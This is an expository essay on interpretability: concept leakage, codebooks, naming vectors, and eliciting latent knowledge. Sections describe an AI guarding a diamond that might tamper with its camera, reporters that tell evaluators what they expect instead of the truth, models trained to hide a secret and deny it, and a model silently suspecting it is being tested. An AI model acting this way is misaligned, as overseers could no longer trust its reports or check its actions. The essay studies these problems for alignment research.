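A unit can have the right name and still carry information that the name doesn't cover. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to assign a label.

Suppose such a model has to tell eagles from sparrows, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "has wings". The correct value is "yes" for both birds, so the concept should be useless for this task. But if the model gives eagles a probability of 0.9 and sparrows 0.7, the next network can separate them perfectly. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as the information that the probabilities ĉ add about the label y when the yes-or-no values c are already known:

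leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. Knowing that both birds have wings leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the probabilities remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage, since "has wings" was right for every bird. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore tests for leakage separately. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains classifiers on the least relevant concept, the two least relevant, and so on. If the learned concepts predict the label better than the true values do, they contain extra information.

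*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even through concepts unrelated to the task, and the leakage grew with the number of random concepts. The paper also examined three remedies, none of which fully prevented leakage: training the concepts before choosing a task, adding unnamed units to hold the extra information, and removing correlations between concepts.

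A codebook prevents the simplest kind of leakage because each code is either present or absent, with no intermediate values such as 0.7 or 0.9 to carry extra information. But a codebook with many entries can still leak information through the choice of entry. Suppose a person names both code 12 and code 40 "blue", but the model uses code 12 for blue cubes and code 40 for blue spheres. A classifier that receives the codes can then infer an object's shape from its "colour". A more realistic case is DisParQ, whose appearance codes contain information about the class of the whole image.

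*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let information bypass the named concepts, and that forcing them to rely on the concepts alone can make them much worse at their task. A short list of names often leaves out information the task needs. The extra information is a problem mainly when a reader assumes it isn't there.

### Finding words for vectors without codes

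Naming may not require codes at all. In many systems that answer questions about images, a vision model passes continuous vectors, called visual tokens, to a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, look for words that match these vectors without training anything new:

1. The language model processes about three million image captions, and the method stores the vectors it computes for words in context at eight of its layers.
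2. For a visual token, the method finds the five stored vectors that are most similar in direction.
3. The words and captions that those vectors came from serve as the description. A patch showing part of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged the descriptions from the patch, its surroundings and the five words, without seeing the captions. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. With LatentLens, 68% of tokens were interpretable, averaged over 15 models and the layers studied. Two older methods, which compare tokens with the language model's fixed input or output vectors for words, reached 32% and 24%. GPT-5's judgements agreed fairly well with human ones (kappa 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

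The criterion is generous, because one good word out of five is enough, and that word may name something related to the patch or something elsewhere in the image. A reader who doesn't know which word is the good one would learn less than you'd expect from the 68%. The descriptions don't seem to depend on a vision model that has learned from text, because tokens from DINOv2 were also consistently interpretable.

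The method itself can also produce wrong names. In three larger or more heavily trained systems, the scores dropped sharply at some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the hubs, and about 50% to 80% of tokens were then interpretable at every layer.

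LatentLens weakens the case for using codebooks to make vectors nameable, but codebooks still have some advantages. A codebook is a finite list that a person can check once, whereas LatentLens finds new words for each token, which may not cover everything in the vector. Krojer and colleagues didn't study whether the descriptions predict how the model behaves, so a token that matches "clocks" may affect the answer for some other reason.

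### What labels, interventions and corrections can repair

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues includes a way to count shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the model reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. The model makes no mistakes in its decisions if, for every g in the training data:

β(α(g)) = β(g)

For the car, a scene with neither a red light nor a pedestrian must be reported correctly, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the three scenes that require stopping can be reported as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, of which 26 are wrong. The same counting shows how much different additions to the training would help, if the model fits the data perfectly:

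| Added to the training | Wrong readings left | Is the swap still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | Yes |
| Rebuilding the image | 5 | Yes |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 8 | No |
| Emergency driving, where only pedestrians require stopping | 3 | No |
| Rebuilding the image and either of the last two | 1 | No |

Training a model to reconstruct images forces it to represent different combinations of concepts differently, but doesn't determine which name belongs to which combination. Most codebooks and slots are trained this way, so they have this problem. A few labels or a second task can determine the names. Labels do so only if they cover the right cases, and they can also train a unit to match what annotators tend to write, much as a reporter can learn to give the answers people expect.

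In practice, partial labels work less reliably than the count suggests. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add digits after seeing only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. They scored how well the models identified the digits themselves, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
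| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuilding the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Partial digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Partial labels and a term that favours using all digits equally | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The columns are three designs for combining a network with a rule. Without any remedy, the models scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. No single remedy was enough, and one design stayed below 50 even with all three. Training on a second task worked better in another experiment, where models that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored at least 98 on the digits in all three designs.

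On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered its score for choosing the right action from 71 to 68. Part of the problem was that annotators had marked the concepts needed for turning left as absent in many scenes, and the model learned to report them as absent every time.

Interventions help most when they change the image instead of the unit. Adding a pedestrian to an empty road and checking which unit responds would immediately expose the swap in the car. Switching the unit on could reveal the swap only if a decoder then redrew the scene, because a pedestrian would appear instead of a red light.

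A person can then correct the name, as long as the unit stands for one thing. Renaming is enough for the swapped car, but not for a unit that responds to both red lights and pedestrians. The corrections tested on *Neural Concept Binder*, merging and deleting codes, aren't enough either, because they can't split a code that mixes two concepts. Merging could also hide leakage. If someone merges the two "blue" codes in the list but the classifier still receives them separately, the list no longer shows that one went with cubes and the other with spheres.

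When nobody can remove a shortcut, the model can still indicate which names are uncertain. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes lowering a model's confidence in the concepts that shortcuts affect, while keeping its decisions accurate. In the car example, an equal mixture of the correct and swapped models would always stop for a lone pedestrian, but would give only a 50% probability that the thing in the road was a pedestrian. A person would then know to check that name before using it in an ambulance.

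## Whether readable parts reveal what a model knows

Even if every code in a model had a correct name, someone reading the codes might miss some of the model's latent knowledge, the facts it uses but does not state. People most need this knowledge when they can't check the model's answer themselves.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

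Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But if the predictor correctly predicts that tampering will change what the camera shows, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

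People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and two different reporters do equally well on those. A direct translator works out the answer from what the predictor has inferred. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

| What happens | Can people label the scene correctly? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
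|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief makes the camera replay old video, then takes it | No | Gone | Still there |

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the value the system itself believes is most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will copy the evaluator instead of being honest. Even with perfect feedback in training, a method that judges systems only by their behaviour may produce one that copies the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training scenes.

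The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, but it gives researchers a reason to look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

A direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to ours. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor may instead store what is at each point in space. The translator then has to find the diamond among those points and match its location to one of the person's three options.

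This is tedious but understandable. A harder case is an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that people don't understand. Whether someone has tampered with the camera still has a clear answer, but nobody could recognise the evidence for it. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people can't even recognise the model's internal variables as abstractions.

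In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge"), the Alignment Research Center writes that all its counterexamples to proposed solutions depend on a mismatch between people's concepts and the model's. But Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system share the same variables, and their theorem still holds. So shared concepts would make translation easier without guaranteeing that training finds the translator.

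A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours also weakens a natural remedy, penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty may favour the translator when the predictor is small. The simulator's size depends only on people, but the definitions can grow as the predictor gets larger and its concepts move further from ours, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. Codes that matched human concepts would keep the definitions short.

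### Reading the parts without a reporter

A proposal for inherently interpretable architectures goes further and removes the reporter, whose account of the predictor can be false. Designers would build the model from parts that people can read, such as a graph of concepts, and the model would compute with those parts directly. Any plan to deceive people would then have to be somewhere in the graph.

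The proposal favours discrete autoencoders, such as the VQ-VAE, because they connect continuous perception to symbols that the rest of the model can reason with. Image generators use these autoencoders, which also suggests that such symbols can carry a lot of information.

Under this proposal, researchers would start with a small model they understand, predict what it will learn from certain data and how quickly, and enlarge it only if the predictions are correct. This tests understanding much more strictly than checking whether the examples of a code look alike.

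According to the proposal, people may still need some translation because the underlying computations are mathematical. This is a large limitation for codebooks, since direct access to one gives only index numbers. Whoever works out what the numbers stand for is doing the reporter's job and can make similar mistakes.

Reading the codes can also depend on a second network. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) gives a language model a codebook for its reasoning steps, learned from reasoning rendered as images. A text-recognition decoder then turns the codes into readable text. The codes are part of the model's reasoning, but anyone who reads the text relies on the decoder.

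### Whether capable systems arrive at similar concepts

Built-in parts such as codebooks and object slots would be easier for people to understand if models tended to form human concepts anyway. According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, sufficiently capable systems do tend to form similar concepts.

The main argument is that the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. Any system with limited memory has a reason to keep those numbers and discard the rest. Similarly, the atoms of a diamond move together, so one position can replace the separate positions of all its atoms. Another argument is that models learn from photographs and texts made by people, so the data already reflect human interests.

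Some of the evidence supports the hypothesis. The original VQ-VAE was trained without labels, yet its codes matched phonemes far better than chance, and people could recognise many of the parts that DisParQ found in DINOv2's features. But most codes in the game-playing agent IRIS did not match any single thing. The same-object signal was strong in DINOv2 and weak in MAE, although both learned from images without labels. What a model learns therefore depends on its training task as well as on the world.

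A small experiment with two autoencoders trained on pictures of clothing also had mixed results. In both, researchers could make a shoe taller by moving its internal vector in one direction. In the larger autoencoder, this also made the shoe brighter, and the researchers could not separate the two properties.

Two models can hold the same information but divide it differently. For example, a red circle might always move right along a row of ten cells while a blue one bounces back and forth. One model might store three variables: the red circle's position, the blue circle's position and the blue circle's direction. Another might store the state of each cell, such as "empty" or "contains a blue circle moving left". Both can predict the next frame perfectly, but a reader can find the blue circle's direction in a single variable of the first model and has to search ten cells for it in the second.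 The first model resembles one with a slot for each object, and the second resembles one with a code for each grid position.

The hypothesis alone therefore doesn't guarantee readable parts, which also require each shared concept to have its own unit. The hypothesis is most convincing for ordinary things like diamonds and doors. It is less useful for a system that knows more than people do, since part of that system's advantage may come from concepts people lack.

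### A fact that no single code contains

Suppose that two switches control the vault's camera, which shows live video if both switches are in the same position and a recording otherwise. In the predictor, code 38 is active when switch 1 is up, and code 187 is active when switch 2 is up. Christiano and colleagues mention a translator that tests whether nodes 38 and 187 of a predictor are equal. In this example, that test would reveal whether the video is live.

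| Code 38 (switch 1 up) | Code 187 (switch 2 up) | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Live video |
| Off | On | A recording |
| On | Off | A recording |
| On | On | Live video |

"The camera shows a recording" is the exclusive-or of the two codes, which means that it is true when exactly one of them is active. If the four cases are equally likely, the camera shows a recording half the time, so a person who knows neither code has one bit of uncertainty. Learning that code 38 is active doesn't help, because the camera still shows a recording in half of the remaining cases. With F for the fact, A and B for the codes and H for uncertainty, the information that the codes give is:

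I(F; A) = H(F) − H(F | A) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(F; B) = H(F) − H(F | B) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(F; A, B) = H(F) − H(F | A, B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A complete and correct list of code meanings would include "switch 1 is up" and "switch 2 is up" but nothing about recordings. Both codes are consistent, but examples of either would show live video as often as recordings. Modularity and compactness would not detect the difference either, because they compare one unit with one factor at a time. A person who knew the wiring could use the list to work out whether a video was a recording, but the list doesn't help if only the model has learned the wiring.

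DINOv2 has no dedicated unit for whether two patches belong to the same object, but a probe can find this by multiplying the two patches' vectors. Searching for such combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a codebook of 512 codes has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Checking every pair can still miss a fact that depends on whether an odd number of three particular codes are active.

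Few real facts will be hidden this perfectly, because the example depends on the switches being independent and up exactly half the time. If each switch were up 90% of the time, knowing either code alone would remove 0.21 of the 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the camera. A careful search of single codes would then find some information about the camera, but not the rule.

Swapping codes can reveal the rule if the live video and the recording look different. Suppose a thief is in the room and the recording shows no one there. Changing code 38 alone makes the thief appear in or disappear from the predicted video, while changing both codes makes no difference. Four runs cover every combination of the two codes. If the room contains only the diamond, the live video and the recording look the same, so no swap has a visible effect.

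### Knowledge in the rest of the network

In the switch example, the codes describe the scene, but the rule connecting the switches to the camera is in the network that processes the codes. Likewise, a chess model could have a readable code for every piece on the board, and people still couldn't tell from those codes which move the model ranks highest. A codebook near the input is therefore more useful for finding out what a model has detected than what it has inferred from it.

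Designers can put codebooks deeper in the network so that intermediate conclusions also pass through codes. Tamkin and colleagues did this with language models, but the codebooks made the Wikipedia model less accurate at predicting text. Fitting a codebook to a finished model, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids that loss. However, the model still uses its original vectors, so details that the codes leave out can affect its output.

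A more powerful probe can find combinations of codes, but its results may overstate what the model knows. The probe could learn to compare the two switches even if the model never does. The codes would contain the information, but it wouldn't be latent knowledge, because the model wouldn't be using it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would need to change the codes and check whether the model's later computations change as they would if it did.

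### Too many readings that fit

Even a reporter that translates honestly may attach the wrong meanings to words. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its words, and the same set of sentences can usually be true under many interpretations. A reporter supplies an interpretation by linking words like "diamond" to parts of the predictor, and training rewards any set of links that makes the trainers' answers true. The reporter might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs if that happened to give the right answers. Reasoning shortcuts are a smaller version of this problem.

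How serious the problem is depends on how freely a reader may combine the parts. Suppose people have labelled 20 scenes with yes or no, and a codebook has 512 codes that turn on and off at random and have nothing to do with the question. Any one reading has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching all 20 answers. The table shows how many would match by accident:

| Permitted readings | Number of readings | Expected accidental matches |
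|---|---|---|
| One code is active, or is inactive | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| Two codes match, or differ | 261,632 | 0.25 |
| An odd number of three codes is active, or an even number | About 44 million | 42 |

A reader who accepts only single codes will rarely mistake a coincidence for a finding, but will miss facts like the one about the camera. If they also search triples, they can expect dozens of false discoveries. Dense vectors allow many more readings, so a short list of discrete codes is an advantage here.

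More labels quickly eliminate accidental matches. With 40 labeled scenes, the expected number of triples that match by accident falls to about 0.00004. But no number of correct labels can eliminate a reading that tracks what people would believe, because that reading gives the right answer in every scene people can label.

The objection comes with two suggestions. One is to train the reporter to imitate experts who analyse networks' inner workings, so that it has to pay attention to the predictor's structure. The other is to track each unit throughout training, since a word's history often helps settle what it refers to. Codebooks would make tracking easier because every entry has an index number, although an entry's meaning can change and some training methods move rarely used entries.

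### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Recent experiments on eliciting knowledge mostly study language models. None of those described here used codebooks or slots, but they test whether looking inside a model reveals knowledge that doesn't appear in its output.

Several studies use models with a planted secret, so researchers know the right answer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied models that give hints about a word without saying it. It tracked the probability of the secret word, such as "smile", through the model's layers and chose layer 32 to look for it.

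In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained each model to use a secret while denying that it knew it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, and its guesses generally improved when it was given information from inside the trained model, including features from sparse autoencoders. The same kind of information usually didn't help when it came from the original model, which had no secret, and this suggests that the useful information came from the secret itself.

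The best methods, however, used only the model's inputs and outputs, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing its secret internally at that moment, which leaves nothing to find. Codes would presumably have the same limitation, because a code for the secret would appear only when the model used the secret. A person would therefore have to choose inputs that make the model use it.

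Planted secrets may also be unrealistically easy or hard to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. For example, Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had the knowledge. The test contained 90 questions and over 1,500 facts. Training on unrelated examples of honesty made the answers more truthful, but no method eliminated false answers.

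When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. In this case, researchers could detect falsehoods from dense features without giving the model readable parts.

Natural language autoencoders come closer to the idea of a codebook, with English text in place of learned codes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a language model's internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This objective doesn't require the text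 to be true or even readable, so they kept it readable by starting from summaries of ordinary text and penalising large changes from that style.

The descriptions sometimes included false details, such as a king whom the input never mentioned, but their general themes were usually right. They also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, suspected it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Such descriptions were more common for tests than for real conversations, and less common after researchers made the tests more realistic. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The model's rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time.

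Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successfully rebuilding a vector from its description shows only that the description identifies the vector. A false description could identify it as well as a true one if the rebuilding network has learned which vector goes with it. In their view, the internal state behind the apparent suspicion might only indicate that a prompt looks artificial. This is close to the objection from logic, because a description can fit every vector under an unintended reading.

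The describer might also supply the knowledge itself, since it is a language model too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by teaching the target model facts that the describer didn't know. It found that describers may fail when the answer can't be worked out from the input text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found more encouraging results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own internal vectors than when it read the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions brought out information that Qwen3-8B couldn't reliably report from the text, although the model that wrote the descriptions may have made some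 of the inferences. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so what counts as latent knowledge depends on the model.

With longer training, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period even as the rebuilt vectors became more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to people may contribute little to rebuilding the vectors, so training replaces it with other information. A codebook that learns to rebuild pixels or features has the same weakness. After early training, the descriptions also got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because a model's state contains little information about what it would have done without the hint.

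Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words how the internal vectors of a model with a secret word differ from those of the original model. This recovered the word for most of the models. Even before a model has produced any text, the method can also reveal the purpose of its extra training. Codebooks might allow a similar comparison if both versions used the same codes.

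### What readable parts would still add

Readable parts could help people investigate a model even if they don't solve the whole problem. People can use a list of active codes to decide where to look. If they suspect that two codes work together, they can test all four combinations, with each code on or off, which isn't possible with continuous vectors.

A codebook can also show that part of a model lacks some information. If the network after the codebook depends only on the codes, and a live scene and a recorded one produce the same codes, that network can't distinguish them, whatever rules it has learned. People can conclude this without knowing what the codes mean. The conclusion doesn't hold if information can bypass the codes, as it can in CLVQ-VAE.

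Swaps could also help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In the scene with only the diamond, the live video and the recording look the same, and changing code 38 changes whether the camera is live but not what it shows. A direct translator should then change its answer to "Is the video live?", but a human simulator should not, because it uses only the video and the actions. This test uses the predictor's internal state, so Friedl and colleagues' theorem about judging behaviour alone doesn't rule it out. But researchers would first have to know that code 38 affects the camera, and a reporter that responds to the code could still misinterpret it.
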